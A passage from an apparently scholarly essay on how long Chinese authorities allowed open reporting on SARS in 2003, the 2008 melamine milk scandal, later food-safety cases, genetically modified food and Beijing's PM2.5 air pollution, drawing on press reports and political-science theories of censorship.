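The national figures come from WHO tallies and official announcements, as reported by CIDRAP's *Only 35 'probable' SARS cases in US, says CDC*, Dawn, CIDRAP's *Chinese SARS numbers soar with disclosure of Beijing cases* and ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*. Dawn gives Beijing's previous figure as 44 instead of 37, so the count rose about eight- or ninefold in one announcement. The ministry's lies don't account for the whole increase, because more than 200 of the newly disclosed patients were in military hospitals, which ran a separate health system and had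 withheld their numbers from the ministry until mid-April.

### What the press could print

The next morning's newspapers attacked the two dismissed officials. The *China Business Times* ran the front-page headline "Zhang Wenkang and Meng Xuenong negligent, lose government jobs", The New Zealand Herald reported. Under the instructions of 17 April, state media also published daily case numbers for every province.

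Some magazines went much further than the headlines. *China takes step backward in media openness* (Iritani, 2003) reports that the weeklies *Sanlian Life Weekly* and *China Newsweek* and the business magazine *Caijing* wrote extensively about Jiang's allegations, the dismissals and the weakness of rural health care. *Caijing*'s editor, Hu Shuli, had published a section on SARS on 20 February and later put three groups of reporters on the story for the issue of 20 April, so they were at work before the dismissals. The magazine also investigated how the disease had spread inside hospitals, according to Nieman Reports' *Lessons From SARS Coverage*. *Caijing*'s decision to start reporting without waiting for permission is the kind of testing of limits that Repnikova describes.

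Newspapers could admit that officials had mishandled the epidemic, but they had to blame local officials or "the media" and show the central government coming to the rescue, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*. Nobody could discuss how censorship, the Party or the central government had helped the disease to spread. This closely fits Shao's distinction between complaints about performance and challenges to Party rule, except that papers could attack Zhang Wenkang, a central minister, only after the Central Committee had removed him. *Party journalism vs. market journalism* compared SARS coverage in *People's Daily* and the more commercial *Beijing Youth News* and found that both basically followed the Party's policy on what to release.

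Ordinary people had less freedom to discuss SARS than reporters did. On 23 April, three days after the government admitted to 339 cases in the capital, *People's Daily* reported that a person had been arrested and charged with spreading rumours for sending messages about an undiagnosed contagious disease in Beijing. On 3 May Shanghai's government issued a notice against using the internet to spread "harmful or false information". The Ministry of Public Security counted 107 investigations of people who had spread SARS "rumours" online or by phone, and official accounts suggest that some of them had only passed information to friends. These cases are hard to reconcile with the King team's finding that censors cared mainly about offline gatherings. Fear of panic may explain them, as it may explain the deletion of posts about salt in 2011.

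### How the window closed

Restrictions began during the period of openness. By the end of April, Xinhua had dismissed two editors for publishing a confidential SARS document. The same month, Zhang Dongming, a former Guangdong propaganda official, became editor of *Southern Weekend*. In May, the authorities blacked out a CNN interview that criticised the government's handling of the epidemic. These measures had limited targets, and Chinese magazines went on investigating.

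In June the restrictions reached magazines. The authorities kept *Caijing*'s issue of 20 June off the newsstands, although subscribers received it by post. The magazine denied that it was under any government restriction. The issue also carried a report on a Shanghai financial scandal possibly involving senior officials, so SARS may not have been the only reason, or the reason at all. Better evidence of restrictions on SARS coverage comes from Voice of America, which reported on 24 June that SARS was again on the list of subjects closed to Chinese media. WHO lifted its warning against travel to Beijing the same day. By early July the Propaganda Department had instructed at least one television station not to invite academics to discuss the government's handling of SARS.

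So the space for open reporting narrowed as the epidemic ended. If public discontent also fell in those weeks, Lorentzen's model predicts that the space should have widened, but nobody appears to have measured discontent at the time. Gueorguiev and Malesky's idea of invited criticism fits better. In April the leaders needed accurate numbers from officials who had lied to them, and they needed the public to accept quarantine, which by 7 May covered 18,000 people in Beijing. Zeitlin argues that they loosened controls on the media partly to win that acceptance. By late June both needs were less urgent. The political scientist Richard Baum gave Iritani a different explanation, a "mini-conservative backlash" against Hu and Wen, who may have moved ahead of their colleagues. The timing is consistent with either explanation, and both may be right.

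### The detention of Jiang Yanyong and the Southern Metropolis Daily cases

Jiang was a national hero for a time in 2003, though the military kept him under surveillance. In February 2004 he wrote to senior leaders asking the Party to admit that its crackdown on the 1989 protests had been wrong. Officers detained him and his wife on 1 June. They released him on 20 July, according to Amnesty International's *Further Information on UA 200/04* (2004), but he stayed under house arrest until about March 2005. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Authorities Free Dr. Jiang Yanyong from House Arrest* (2005) notes that the police never charged him.

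Jakes, in *Prisoner of Conscience*, judged Jiang Yanyong's letter about 1989 "the more immediate cause" of his detention. The circumstances support her view. He was detained fourteen months after the SARS letter, his captors made him watch a film that justified the 1989 crackdown, and the only official explanation was that he had "recently violated" military discipline. The SARS letter may have made his treatment harsher, since two protégés of Jiang Zemin, the former president who still headed the military, had lost their jobs because of it. But the evidence does not support the claim that China imprisoned Jiang Yanyong for exposing SARS.

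The prosecutions at *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a popular Guangzhou newspaper, are harder to interpret. In December 2003 the paper broke the news of a suspected SARS case in the city, the first since July. In early January officials from the city prosecutor's office held its editor-in-chief, Cheng Yizhong, for eight hours, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Police Detain Editor Who Broke SARS Story* (2004). They also detained Yu Huafeng, the general manager, and Li Minying, a former editor, less than a month after the report. On 19 March a court sentenced Yu to 12 years in prison and Li to 11 on corruption charges, and police arrested Cheng the same day. On appeal in June the court cut Yu's sentence to eight years. It cut Li's to six, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Journalists’ sentences reduced* (2004), or to five, according to Radio Free Asia's *Guangzhou Cuts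 Editors Sentences Amid Public Anger* (2004). Cheng left detention after five months without a prison sentence, but lost his post and Party membership.

The evidence for a link to SARS is the timing and who was questioned. The Jamestown Foundation's *Provincial Politics And The Death Of Free Media In China* reports that police also questioned six other editors after the front-page report, which would be odd if they were only investigating one manager's bribes. A provincial spokesman told China Daily (2004) that talk of other motives was groundless and that Yu had been under surveillance since the end of 2003. That defence is weak because the SARS report also appeared at the end of 2003.

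The paper had also angered officials by breaking the story of Sun Zhigang, a young graphic designer who died in March 2003 after a beating in police custody in Guangzhou. The resulting outcry led the State Council to ban abuses in holding centres for migrants. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Yu Huafeng* treats the arrests as part of a crackdown on the paper's aggressive reporting in general. SARS probably helped to trigger the January questioning, while the long sentences were more likely punishment for the paper's whole record. Either way, the window had closed six months earlier.

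### What outlasted the window

On 12 May 2003, while the openness lasted, the government issued Regulations on Public Health Emergencies. They provide for an emergency headquarters under the State Council when a serious epidemic or unidentified disease appears, and they require officials to report such emergencies promptly and truthfully. The government also started an online system that let local hospitals report suspected SARS cases directly to the Ministry of Health and the national disease-control centre, bypassing the layers of local government that had stalled the January report.

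The State Council did not issue the Regulations on Open Government Information until 2007, and they took effect on 1 May 2008. They require government bodies to publish certain information and let people request more, but they forbid officials to release anything that endangers state security or social stability. SARS was at most one of their causes, because Guangzhou's disclosure rules had come into force on 1 January 2003, before most people had heard of the disease. During the SARS crisis, a commentator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Media Hail China's War on SARS* said it could "accelerate" such institutions, which seems about right.

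Those who thought SARS had made the state more transparent could cite events as well as rules. In May 2003 Xinhua reported a submarine accident that had killed 70 people, a kind of military disaster the state had traditionally hidden. On 1 December Wen shook hands with AIDS patients on state television, after years in which no senior leader had discussed the disease in public. The Japan Times' *China more open, at least on medical front* (2004) took the authorities' handling of the new SARS case that month as a sign of greater openness about infectious disease, though not about much else.

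The opposing argument is that the state learned to manage crises, and the text of the new emergency regulations supports it. They made officials answerable to their superiors but gave the public no matching right to know. On the day the regulations came out, a Beijing newspaper warned that spreading SARS "rumours" could bring up to five years in prison. Local officials also did not always report honestly to Beijing, and making them personally answerable for local outbreaks gave them a new reason to lie. Huang noted that even after 17 April, the statistics soon showed fewer cases when superiors demanded fewer.

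The second argument explains more than the first. Beijing got information about disease faster, and the public got more published figures, but only after officials had decided to release them. The questioning of the *Southern Metropolis Daily* editors suggests that a newspaper could still get into trouble for reporting an outbreak before officials did, even if the government was willing to acknowledge it. Covid-19 later tested the same arrangement much more severely.

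### The three clocks for SARS

| Clock | Started | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Item: *Caijing*'s issue of 20 June | 20 June 2003 | Same day on newsstands; subscribers kept their copies |
| Window | 20 April 2003 | About 20 June 2003, after two months |
| Topic | 20 April 2003 | Still running ten years later |

The window could end earlier if the dismissal of the Xinhua editors or the blackout of CNN counts as the first central restriction. It would then last between nine days and about four weeks, but would exclude the two months in which Chinese magazines did their most critical work.

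The topic has remained open to discussion for far longer. Beijing Review (2013), an official magazine, published an epidemiologist's recollection that some officials had wanted to keep case numbers secret. The magazine writes for foreigners, so it may have had more freedom than papers for domestic readers, but Jiang also spoke at a SARS anniversary forum in Beijing in 2013, as a photograph published by Michigan Public (2023) shows. Discussing Jiang later became less acceptable than discussing the epidemic. Mainland media did not report his death on 11 March 2023, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Doctor who exposed China's 2003 SARS cover-up dies at 91* (2023), and censors removed at least four essays about his life from WeChat.

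## Food safety and genetically modified food, 2008 to 2024

After SARS, newspapers could discuss the epidemic, but reporting an outbreak before officials did was still dangerous. The same problem returned in 2008 with melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics and fertiliser. Suppliers added it to milk to make the milk look richer in protein in standard tests. It caused kidney stones in babies and killed some of them. The scandal centred on the Sanlu Group, a dairy company in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province. Officials had rated Sanlu among the safest producers and exempted it from mandatory inspection.

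Food safety and genetically modified (GM) food have both stayed open to discussion ever since. The state promoted GM technology, which many people feared. The authorities treated critics in the two debates very differently.

### What reporters knew before the Olympics

Sanlu had received complaints about its baby formula by December 2007, according to state media cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Media Control and the Erosion of an Accountable Party-State in China*. In July 2008 the health bureau of Gansu province sent the Ministry of Health an urgent report on cases in local hospitals. The same month He Feng, a journalist at *Southern Weekend*, investigated a rise in kidney stones among infants in Hubei, Hunan and Jiangxi provinces, and doctors there told him they suspected Sanlu's milk powder. His paper did not publish the article because officials had told the media to avoid negative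 news before the Beijing Olympics in August. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Tightens Grip on Media in Effort to Control Damage* (2008) gives this account. Fu Jianfeng, an editor at the paper, confirmed it on his blog and added that Sanlu had also used its political connections to stop newspapers from reporting the problem.

In August 2008, the Central Propaganda Department issued a 21-point directive to domestic media that put all food safety issues "off-limits", according to a South China Morning Post report cited in CPJ's *Attacks on the Press in 2008* (2009). Because the ban covered the whole subject, it could keep the sick babies out of the news even if the department did not know about them.

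On 2 August Sanlu's managers told their board about the melamine. Fonterra, the New Zealand dairy company that owned 43 percent of Sanlu, pushed for a public recall, but the other directors overruled it. After talking to Fonterra, the New Zealand government contacted Beijing in September. Chinese officials said they had not known until then, while a Fonterra spokesman believed the central government had known in August. Gansu's report suggests that the Ministry of Health had received a warning even earlier, though it doesn't show that anyone senior had read the warning.

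### The naming of Sanlu

On 11 September 2008 Jian Guangzhou, a reporter at the Shanghai newspaper *Oriental Morning Post*, named the milk powder brand Sanlu in print. China Media Project noted that earlier reports had mentioned only "certain brands". In December the Chinese magazine *New Weekly* chose him as the most outstanding figure of the year. *Journalist hero in '08 exposed tainted milk while others curdled*, an article on Shine, the site of a state-run Shanghai newspaper, credits him with saving the lives of countless children.

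Within two days, on 12 and 13 September, the Propaganda Department ordered all Chinese media to use only Xinhua's articles on the scandal, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders. Editors also received instructions to move the story to less prominent pages and to stress how much attention top officials were paying to it. On 13 September *Southern Weekend* rejected an article by He Feng about holding those responsible to account. Sina, Sohu and NetEase, three of the main web portals, deleted or blocked blogs and articles. On 24 September police summoned Qi Yanchen, a historian in Hebei, for criticising the government's role in an interview with Radio Free Asia.

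The window therefore lasted two days at most, even if it opened on the day of Jian's report, compared with about two months for SARS. The Xinhua-only order was already in force by 15 September, when Chinese media carried a vice-minister of health's announcement that Sanlu's formula had given nearly 10,000 infants kidney stones.

Comment still continued for weeks, and the Jamestown Foundation judged that the affair ended in large-scale open reporting. Both accounts can be right if the order mainly controlled facts about the poisoning and left editors some room for opinion. *Southern Metropolis Daily* asked how the Chinese media had contributed to the tragedy. In October a Hunan newspaper published an editorial on the ways to buy a journalist's conscience. It compared a journalist to a ship's lookout, whom political power customarily blindfolds, but was mostly about companies that pay for favourable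 coverage. It cited a memo circulating online in which Sanlu's public relations firm recommended a three-million-yuan advertising deal with the search engine Baidu in return for deleting bad news. Baidu said it had refused. China Media Project, which translated the editorial, observed that no Chinese outlet could directly discuss press controls or the demand for positive propaganda before the Games. The editorial's one sentence about political power was probably close to the limit of what could be published.

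### Whom people could blame

The official count of sick children rose from nearly 10,000 to about 53,000 within a week, and then the Ministry of Health stopped updating it for more than two months. Newspapers could print the toll but depended on the ministry for the figures. During the gap, Human Rights Watch accused Beijing of refusing to release new ones in *Censorship Isn't Good for China's Health* (2008). In early December the ministry announced 294,000 sick infants, of whom 51,900 had needed hospital treatment, according to Radio Free Asia's *Melamine Cases Surge in China* (2008). The ministry also said that six babies may have died from the milk, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

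The government quickly punished officials. On 22 September Li Changjiang, the head of the national quality inspection agency, resigned, and the authorities dismissed Wu Xianguo, the Party secretary of Shijiazhuang. China Daily (2008) reported an official finding that both men were responsible. Shijiazhuang's mayor had already lost his post.

In January 2009 a court in Shijiazhuang sentenced Tian Wenhua, Sanlu's former chairwoman, to life imprisonment and three other executives to between five and 15 years, according to China Daily (2009). It also sentenced two suppliers to death. One, Zhang Yujun, had produced more than 770 tonnes of protein powder laced with melamine. The state executed both men on 24 November 2009, according to Xinhua's *Two executed in China over tainted milk scandal* (2009).

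Evidence at the trial suggested that Sanlu had hidden the news before the Olympics under pressure from local officials in Shijiazhuang. *Verdicts in tainted milk cases upheld* (Cui Xiaohuo, 2009) reported this in China Daily, an official newspaper. Chinese newspapers could not report that the Propaganda Department had also wanted silence before the Games. This is Shao's boundary again, here between a city government and a central department.

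Punishment was much lighter for officials than for suppliers. Hebei disciplined 24 local officials in March 2009. The next month, two previously disciplined officials had new posts (Xie, 2009, *Milk scam officials get fresh positions*). By December, Li Changjiang was a deputy head of the national office against pornographic and illegal publications (Chen, 2009, *Tainted milk official in new role*). China Daily published both reports, so even these reappointments were open to discussion.

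### The imprisonment of Zhao Lianhai

Zhao Lianhai had edited a publication on food and product safety, and his son was one of the children with kidney stones. He set up a website called "Kidney Stone Babies" and encouraged parents to sue the dairy companies. The parents wanted more medical research, treatment for long-term illness and compensation for families the official scheme had left out. Police repeatedly harassed him and briefly detained him, according to CECC's *Authorities Release Prominent Tainted Milk Activist, Zhao Lianhai, on Medical Parole* (2011). On 13 November 2009, eleven days before the execution of the two suppliers, they detained him on formal charges.

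A Beijing court tried Zhao in March 2010 and sentenced him in November to two and a half years in prison for "provoking quarrels and making trouble". As evidence, the court cited several press conferences, a restaurant outing on the first anniversary of the scandal, and demonstrations outside courts hearing Sanlu-related cases. It also noted that journalists had been present and that people had held up signs. The court said Zhao had exploited "hot-button social issues" to make people gather, but did not explain how the restaurant outing had seriously disturbed public order. It also refused to hear his witnesses or watch his video evidence.

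One of Zhao's lawyers, Li Fangping, told the South China Morning Post that similar cases usually brought sentences of six to eight months. Another of Zhao's lawyers posted the judgment on his blog and was told to take it down. Zhao then dismissed his lawyers and gave up his appeal, which Li attributed to official pressure. Zhao left prison on medical parole on 28 December 2010. A blog post published in his name said that he had admitted guilt and hoped people would let the matter quiet down.

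The judgment is unusually direct evidence for the collective-action explanation of Chinese censorship, because the court named gatherings as the offence. It also shows that even a small gathering could count as an offence. The case would be weaker evidence if Zhao had also attacked the Party's right to rule, but his recorded demands were for medical care and money, which the government claimed to be providing.

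Parents in Sichuan had been treated similarly a few months before the milk scandal. After the earthquake of May 2008 killed their children in badly built schools, police manhandled reporters who covered the parents' vigils. Courts later imprisoned Huang Qi and Tan Zuoren, who had helped the parents.

### Laws on who may release information

The milk scandal, like SARS, led to new rules on reporting. The *Food Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2009) forbids anyone to conceal, delay or falsify the report of a food safety accident. It requires the companies and hospitals involved to report accidents to county health departments, which must pass major cases upwards. Article 82 authorizes the State Council's health department to release overall information on national food safety, risk warnings, and news of major accidents. Provincial departments may release warnings and accident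 news only when the effects are limited to their own areas. The law therefore addressed the silence of companies and local governments, which was one cause of the delay in 2008, but not the order that had kept He Feng's article out of the paper.

Officials still concealed cases under the new law. In January 2010 state media reported claims that the authorities had waited almost a year before warning the public about another batch of toxic milk, according to Common Dreams (2010), an American news site. That June *Southern Weekend* and the magazine *Caijing* challenged the new national standards for raw milk, which lowered the minimum protein content from 2.95 to 2.8 percent and raised the limit on bacteria from 500,000 to 2 million per millilitre. Chinese media called this a 25-year step backwards, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news organisation. The central government sets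 these standards, so the debate had widened beyond dishonest companies.

In 2011 state television exposed pig farms that fed their animals clenbuterol, a drug that makes pork leaner and can poison people who eat the meat. Reports of recycled "gutter oil" in restaurants also multiplied. chinadialogue (2012), now Dialogue Earth, published a collection on a decade of food scandals, with a chapter on leanness drugs and a contribution from a senior official. Food safety was still a permitted subject, but newspapers were losing the reporters who investigated it. *China Economic Times* disbanded the investigative team of Wang Keqin, who had exposed the mishandling of vaccines in 2010. Truthout's *China Moves to Silence Journalists Who Offered Rare Transparency* reports that he declined to say why he had left the paper.

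The 2015 revision added rules aimed at the press and the public. Covington's *China Releases Second Draft Food Safety Law for Public Comment* (2015), a law firm's summary, noted heavier penalties for people who made up food safety stories in the media. Article 120 of the final *China Food Safety Law* (2015) forbids any organisation or individual from inventing or spreading false food safety information. When regulators find information that might mislead consumers, they must check it with experts and companies and promptly publish the result. The law also bans the unauthorised release of risk warnings and accident news. The English translation doesn't state who this ban applies to, so it could cover newspapers as well as local officials.

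These provisions have a reasonable use, since false rumours about food can ruin farmers. But they put journalists at risk in the period before an official finding. In July 2008, He Feng had hospital doctors' suspicions but no laboratory confirmation from the state. Under the 2015 law, a company could have accused him of spreading false information, and regulators would have decided whether he was right. Article 133 gives insiders some help by making employers liable if they dismiss or otherwise retaliate against a worker who reports a violation.

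### Cooking oil in fuel tankers, 2024

On 2 July 2024 the *Beijing News*, a state-backed newspaper, reported that tanker trucks were carrying cooking oil in tanks that had just held fuel made from coal and had not been cleaned. Its reporters had followed trucks in Tianjin and Hebei. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, the report linked the practice to two large producers, Hopefull Grain and Oil Group and a subsidiary of Sinograin, which manages the state's grain reserves. Drivers described the practice as an open secret that saved the cost of cleaning.

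For several days the episode unfolded much as Party doctrine on supervision by public opinion prescribes. Sinograin announced an inspection of its companies on the weekend of 6 and 7 July. State media criticised the company on Monday, as described in USAGM's *China state media slams Sinograin over alleged use of fuel tankers* (2024). On Tuesday the State Council's food safety office set up a task force with other departments and promised severe punishment. At this point the South China Morning Post's *Cooking oil scandal may prompt China to tighten food safety policies* (2024) found only limited censorship and quoted an observer who thought Beijing was facing the problem directly. *China Launches Probe Into Cooking Oil Transportation After Report of Contaminated Tankers* (2024), from the business magazine Caixin, sets out the official steps. Caixin later found that fuel ships were carrying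 cooking oil too.

Censorship then increased. By 12 July, the Weibo account of Han Futao, the chief reporter on the story, had disappeared, along with posts praising him, and a search for his name and newspaper returned nothing, according to Radio Free Asia (2024). Yuchen Li of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle cited Chinese media reports that an app for tracking trucks across the country had stopped working. HRIC reported that some searches about the scandal no longer worked and that China Digital Times had archived many essays that censors later deleted. Freedom House also recorded the removal of posts about the tankers.

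No leaked order shows who decided on these deletions. A central office, Weibo or a company's public relations staff could each have wanted Han's account removed, and the timing alone doesn't show which was responsible. The window lasted from 8 July to 12 July at the latest if the Propaganda Department or the CAC ordered the removal, but it may have lasted longer if Weibo acted alone.

The deletions don't fit well with the theory that censors mainly fear collective action. There were no known protests about the tankers, and Han was a reporter, not an organiser. The disabling of the app fits the theory better, because the app let strangers work together to check where a truck had been. The authorities may again have worried about panic, since consumers rushed to buy cooking oil from small artisanal presses, according to ChinaFile. Roberts's distinction between fear and friction fits better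 than either explanation, because the best-known person in the story lost his account while other users found searches blocked.

Exposés of this kind had become rare by 2024, and ChinaFile asked whether the cause was better regulation or fewer reporters looking. More inspections probably did make some food safer, but the disbanding of investigative teams would have produced the same drop in reports. Fang (2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the tanker story, arguing that China's political system still needs some supervision by the media, so investigative reporting can still have an effect even though commercial outlets now carry more propaganda.

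People in China could also discuss at least one large food scandal in 2025. That July a kindergarten in Tianshui, Gansu, turned out to have coloured its food with industrial pigment, and more than 200 children had raised levels of lead in their blood. State media covered the case, and the provincial government blamed the kindergarten, local officials and health workers who had falsified test results. The blame did not go above the province, much as in 2008. It is less certain how freely people could discuss new cases in 2026, when the CAC's campaign against "malicious hyping" about companies gave food producers another way to attack their critics.

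### Genetically modified food

Scientists make GM crops by inserting genes, often from another species, to produce traits such as resistance to insects. In August 2009, soon after the milk scandal, China's agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two varieties of GM rice and one of GM maize. This was a major step towards commercial planting, and public opposition grew. By 2013 the best-known figures on each side were in a personal quarrel. Cui Yongyuan, a former China Central Television presenter, warned about the risks, and Fang Zhouzi, a biochemist turned science writer, accused him of misleading people.

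The government sided with GM technology in this debate. In December 2013 state media were "working overtime" to persuade the public that GM food was safe (Reuters, 2013, *China tries to convince skeptical public on GM*). On 22 January 2014 Chen Xiwen, a senior rural policy official, said that China could not fall behind in the technology (Zhao and Jin, 2014, *Nation vows to keep up with transgenics*). The agriculture ministry promised stricter standards and better information for consumers (Zhang, 2014, *Genetic modification way of future*).

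At a rural policy conference in late December 2013, Xi Jinping had said that worry about a new technology was normal. He said China should be bold in researching GM crops but careful in bringing them to market, and that large foreign companies must not control that market. *Book Captures Chinese President's Views on GM* (2014), by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, summarised his two points as safety and innovation. The remarks came out only on 25 September 2014, in an official book. *Xi Jinping Endorses GMO Technology* (2014), a post on the Chinese agriculture blog Dim Sums, treated them as an endorsement. Wang's *GM food faces hurdle of fears* (2014) also read them as a sign that China would finally accept GM food. Both readings are fair, but Xi also made doubt respectable by calling it normal.

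Cui released his film before any of this was public. He had put about one million yuan of his own money into it, and in December 2013 he spent ten days in the United States interviewing some 30 officials, academics, campaigners and consumers. On 1 March 2014 he posted the 68-minute documentary on Sina, Tencent and Sohu, where it drew millions of views within days. This was just before the annual meetings of the legislature and of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. As a member of the conference, Cui proposed an investigation into the illegal planting of GM rice.

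Accounts of the dispute mention rebuttals of the film but no deletions. Supporters of the technology called the film misleading, and Fang's side staged tastings of GM rice in 22 cities, according to Dialogue Earth. The ministry and state media answered the critics with science campaigns. Censors may still have intervened in parts of the debate, since most directives never leak and the film's author, a famous member of an official body, had more protection than an ordinary blogger. But three large portals carried a popular film opposing a policy that central officials were promoting, and its author could still submit proposals to a national meeting. Two of those portals, Sina and Sohu, had deleted posts about melamine in September 2008.

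Several things may explain the difference. The leadership had not decided how quickly to allow GM food, so opponents were arguing for a slower version of the policy, not against it. Many of them also blamed the United States and its seed companies, and called Chinese biotechnologists American agents. Xi's own warning about foreign companies partly overlapped with that complaint. The critics were also warning about possible harm, so there were no parents of poisoned children who could demand compensation.

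The critics may have influenced policy. The certificates for GM rice and maize expired on 17 August 2014, and the ministry did not immediately renew them. University of York's *China prohibits researchers from growing genetically modified (GM) rice and corn* (2014) reports that the reasons were unclear. The ministry renewed the certificates in early 2015, but farmers still could not grow the crops for sale. The 2015 Food Safety Law also included fines for selling GM food without the required label, which consumers could use to avoid it.

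After that, official backing grew faster than public support. A survey of some 2,000 Chinese consumers, published in 2018 and cited by Sixth Tone in 2021, found that 46.7 percent viewed GM food negatively and 11.9 percent positively. By 2021 the government had begun to describe dependence on foreign seed technology as a strategic weakness. In December 2023, ten years after Xi's speech, the agriculture ministry issued the first licences for companies to produce and sell GM maize and soybean seed, although public doubt had outlasted the official science campaign. These crops mostly feed animals, which made the approvals easier to accept than approval of GM rice would have been.

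### Why the topics outlasted the organisers

| Clock | Food safety | GM food |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Posts about melamine: portals deleted some within 18 days of Jian's report. Han Futao's Weibo account: gone within ten days of his report | Cui's film: online from 1 March 2014; no known removal |
| Window | 11 September 2008 to 12 or 13 September 2008 | From 25 September 2014, when Xi's remarks appeared; no known central act to restrict discussion |
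| Topic | 11 September 2008; still running in 2025, almost 17 years later | 25 September 2014; still running in 2021, when state media were still discussing public doubt |

GM food fits the definition of a leadership-opened debate poorly, because officials joined a debate that already existed. Cui's film was popular six months before the public could read that Xi considered worry about GM food normal. The window in the table is the period after officials acknowledged the doubts.

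Food safety has remained a subject of public debate because silence about it also hurts the leadership. Xi said in a 2013 speech that people would question the Party's fitness to rule if it could not even manage food safety. Every family buys food, and parents of sick children learn about a problem whether or not a newspaper reports it. Each scandal also has its own culprits, so the government can punish a company and some local officials, announce an improvement and treat the matter as closed. Chinese newspapers could therefore cover food scandals for 16 years without asking why the Propaganda Department banned the subject in August 2008.

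Zhao's group made it harder to close the case because it connected families in different places and kept demanding treatment and compensation after the trials had ended. The authorities harassed and briefly detained Zhao early on, but brought formal charges only fourteen months after the scandal broke, when his group was still meeting. Complaining about Sanlu individually was much less risky than inviting other parents to meet at a restaurant.

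Some people were punished without having organised others. Police questioned Qi Yanchen, who had only given an interview to a foreign broadcaster, and Han Futao lost his account after only publishing an article in a state-backed newspaper. In these cases at least, the heaviest penalty went to the organiser, Zhao, who was sent to prison.

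## Air pollution from the US embassy monitor to the "war on pollution", 2008 to 2014

Newspapers covering the milk scandal had depended on the Ministry of Health for the number of sick children, but reporters covering smog had a source outside the Chinese government. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed an air monitor and began publishing hourly readings, which often contradicted the city's own. Chinese officials spent years asking the embassy to stop, then began publishing the same measurement themselves. By 2014 they were judging provincial governments by it.

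### Why fine particles became political

PM2.5 means airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. Coal burning and vehicle exhaust produce many of them, either directly or through reactions between gases. *Monday Reads*, a blog post by the US environmental law group Earthjustice, explains that they get past the body's defences and lodge deep in the lungs, where they cause heart and lung disease and even early death. Scientists measure them in micrograms per cubic metre. The older measure, PM10, also counts coarser particles such as road dust, so a city can lower its PM10 by watering the streets without reducing fine particles much.

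Until January 2012, Beijing published only PM10 levels, converted into an index. Officials counted each day below a set level on the index as a "Blue Sky Day" and promised a certain number every year. A leaked US cable from November 2009, reproduced in *Cablegate* on the New Zealand news site Scoop, describes the result. From 5 to 8 November, the embassy's monitor registered "Hazardous" air, while the city reported "Lightly Polluted" and "Moderately Polluted" air. The city had just announced meeting its target of 260 Blue Sky Days.

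The two sides measured different particles on different scales, so the contrast doesn't prove that Beijing falsified its readings. There is better evidence of falsification in the national data. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a set of conference slides on a newer paper, cites Ghanem and Zhang's 2014 study of the Blue Sky years. That study found that cities' reported values bunched at the cut-off for a Blue Sky Day, a sign that local authorities had adjusted them.

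### The embassy's readings and the first objections

The embassy installed the monitor before the Beijing Olympics to advise its own staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Embassy air quality data undercut China's own assessments* (2011), but it posted the readings publicly on Twitter. In July 2009 a Foreign Ministry official complained that the figures conflicted with China's and were causing "confusion" and undesirable "social consequences". The Americans refused to stop posting them, according to The Japan Times' *Finer details of atmospheric science in Beijing* (2012). The Chinese public could learn of the complaint only in 2011, when WikiLeaks released the US diplomatic cables describing it.

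The authorities had blocked Twitter in 2009, so few people in China could read it, and the embassy's account had only 9,200 followers in October 2011. But mobile apps displayed the readings and Weibo users reposted them, Dialogue Earth noted at the time. The argument over PM2.5 therefore began with a foreign embassy and Chinese internet users, while the government objected in private.

### The 2011 campaign and the 2012 standard

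Thick smog settled on Beijing in October 2011, and people compared the two sets of figures. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, rebuked a man who had advised wearing masks. It quoted an anonymous doctor as saying that "we shouldn't be living with an American standard", according to the Los Angeles Times article. In November Pan Shiyi, a property developer with millions of Weibo followers, ran an online poll on whether the government should adopt a PM2.5 standard. Tens of thousands of people voted, most of them in favour. Volunteers working with Green Beagle, a Beijing environmental group, took their own readings around the city with portable monitors.

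Later that month the environment ministry published a draft air standard with a PM2.5 limit and invited comments on it. A 2010 draft had left PM2.5 out of the binding limits. Posts that demanded PM2.5 data after the new draft appeared therefore count as invited criticism in Gueorguiev and Malesky's sense. Pan's poll is better evidence of what censors tolerated, because he started it before the ministry invited comments.

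Beijing began publishing PM2.5 readings on 21 January 2012. On 29 February the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the new standard, with limits of 35 micrograms per cubic metre as an annual average and 75 for a single day. Large cities were to start measuring in 2012 and all others by the end of 2015. The air quality categories were lenient, and Dialogue Earth had pointed out that air with three and a half times the PM2.5 level in the World Health Organization's guideline would still count as "excellent".

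Ministry officials were already revising the standard before the campaign, so public pressure probably changed only its content and timing. The South China Morning Post's *US embassy in Beijing turns attention to ozone levels* gives the embassy part of the credit, saying its readings helped push the authorities towards transparency. The State Council acknowledged the problem by setting a limit, so the window and the topic are both timed from 29 February 2012.

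The government's objections to the embassy became public only after that. On 5 June 2012 Wu Xiaoqing, a vice-minister of environmental protection, told reporters that only the Chinese government could publish air-quality information, the Associated Press (2012) reported. The embassy's account had more than 19,000 followers by then, twice as many as in October. Wu said that publishing the readings broke Chinese law and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, Time reported. Foreign Ministry spokesman Liu Weimin said embassies could collect the data for their own staff but "can't release this information to the outside world", the South African Mail & Guardian reported.

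Wu argued that only the Chinese authorities should supply PM2.5 readings. He could hardly argue that the public should not know the figure, because Beijing had been publishing its own readings for more than four months when he spoke. The same principle threatened monitoring by Chinese volunteers. CECC's *State monopoly of environmental quality monitoring and reporting* describes draft rules under which a government-approved organisation would have to check monitoring equipment before anyone could use it.

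### The smog of January 2013

A national network of automatic monitors began publishing PM2.5 readings in 74 cities at the start of 2013. On 12 January the embassy's air-quality index, whose scale normally ends at 500, reached 755. Beijing's official stations also reported several hundred micrograms per cubic metre, many times the new daily limit. Weibo users posted many photographs and readings that weekend. On Monday 14 January *People's Daily* ran a front-page commentary headlined "Beautiful China starts with healthy breathing", borrowing a slogan from the Party congress two months earlier. State television also covered the smog at length. The next day Li Keqiang, then vice-premier, said that the problem had built up over a long time and would take a long time to solve.

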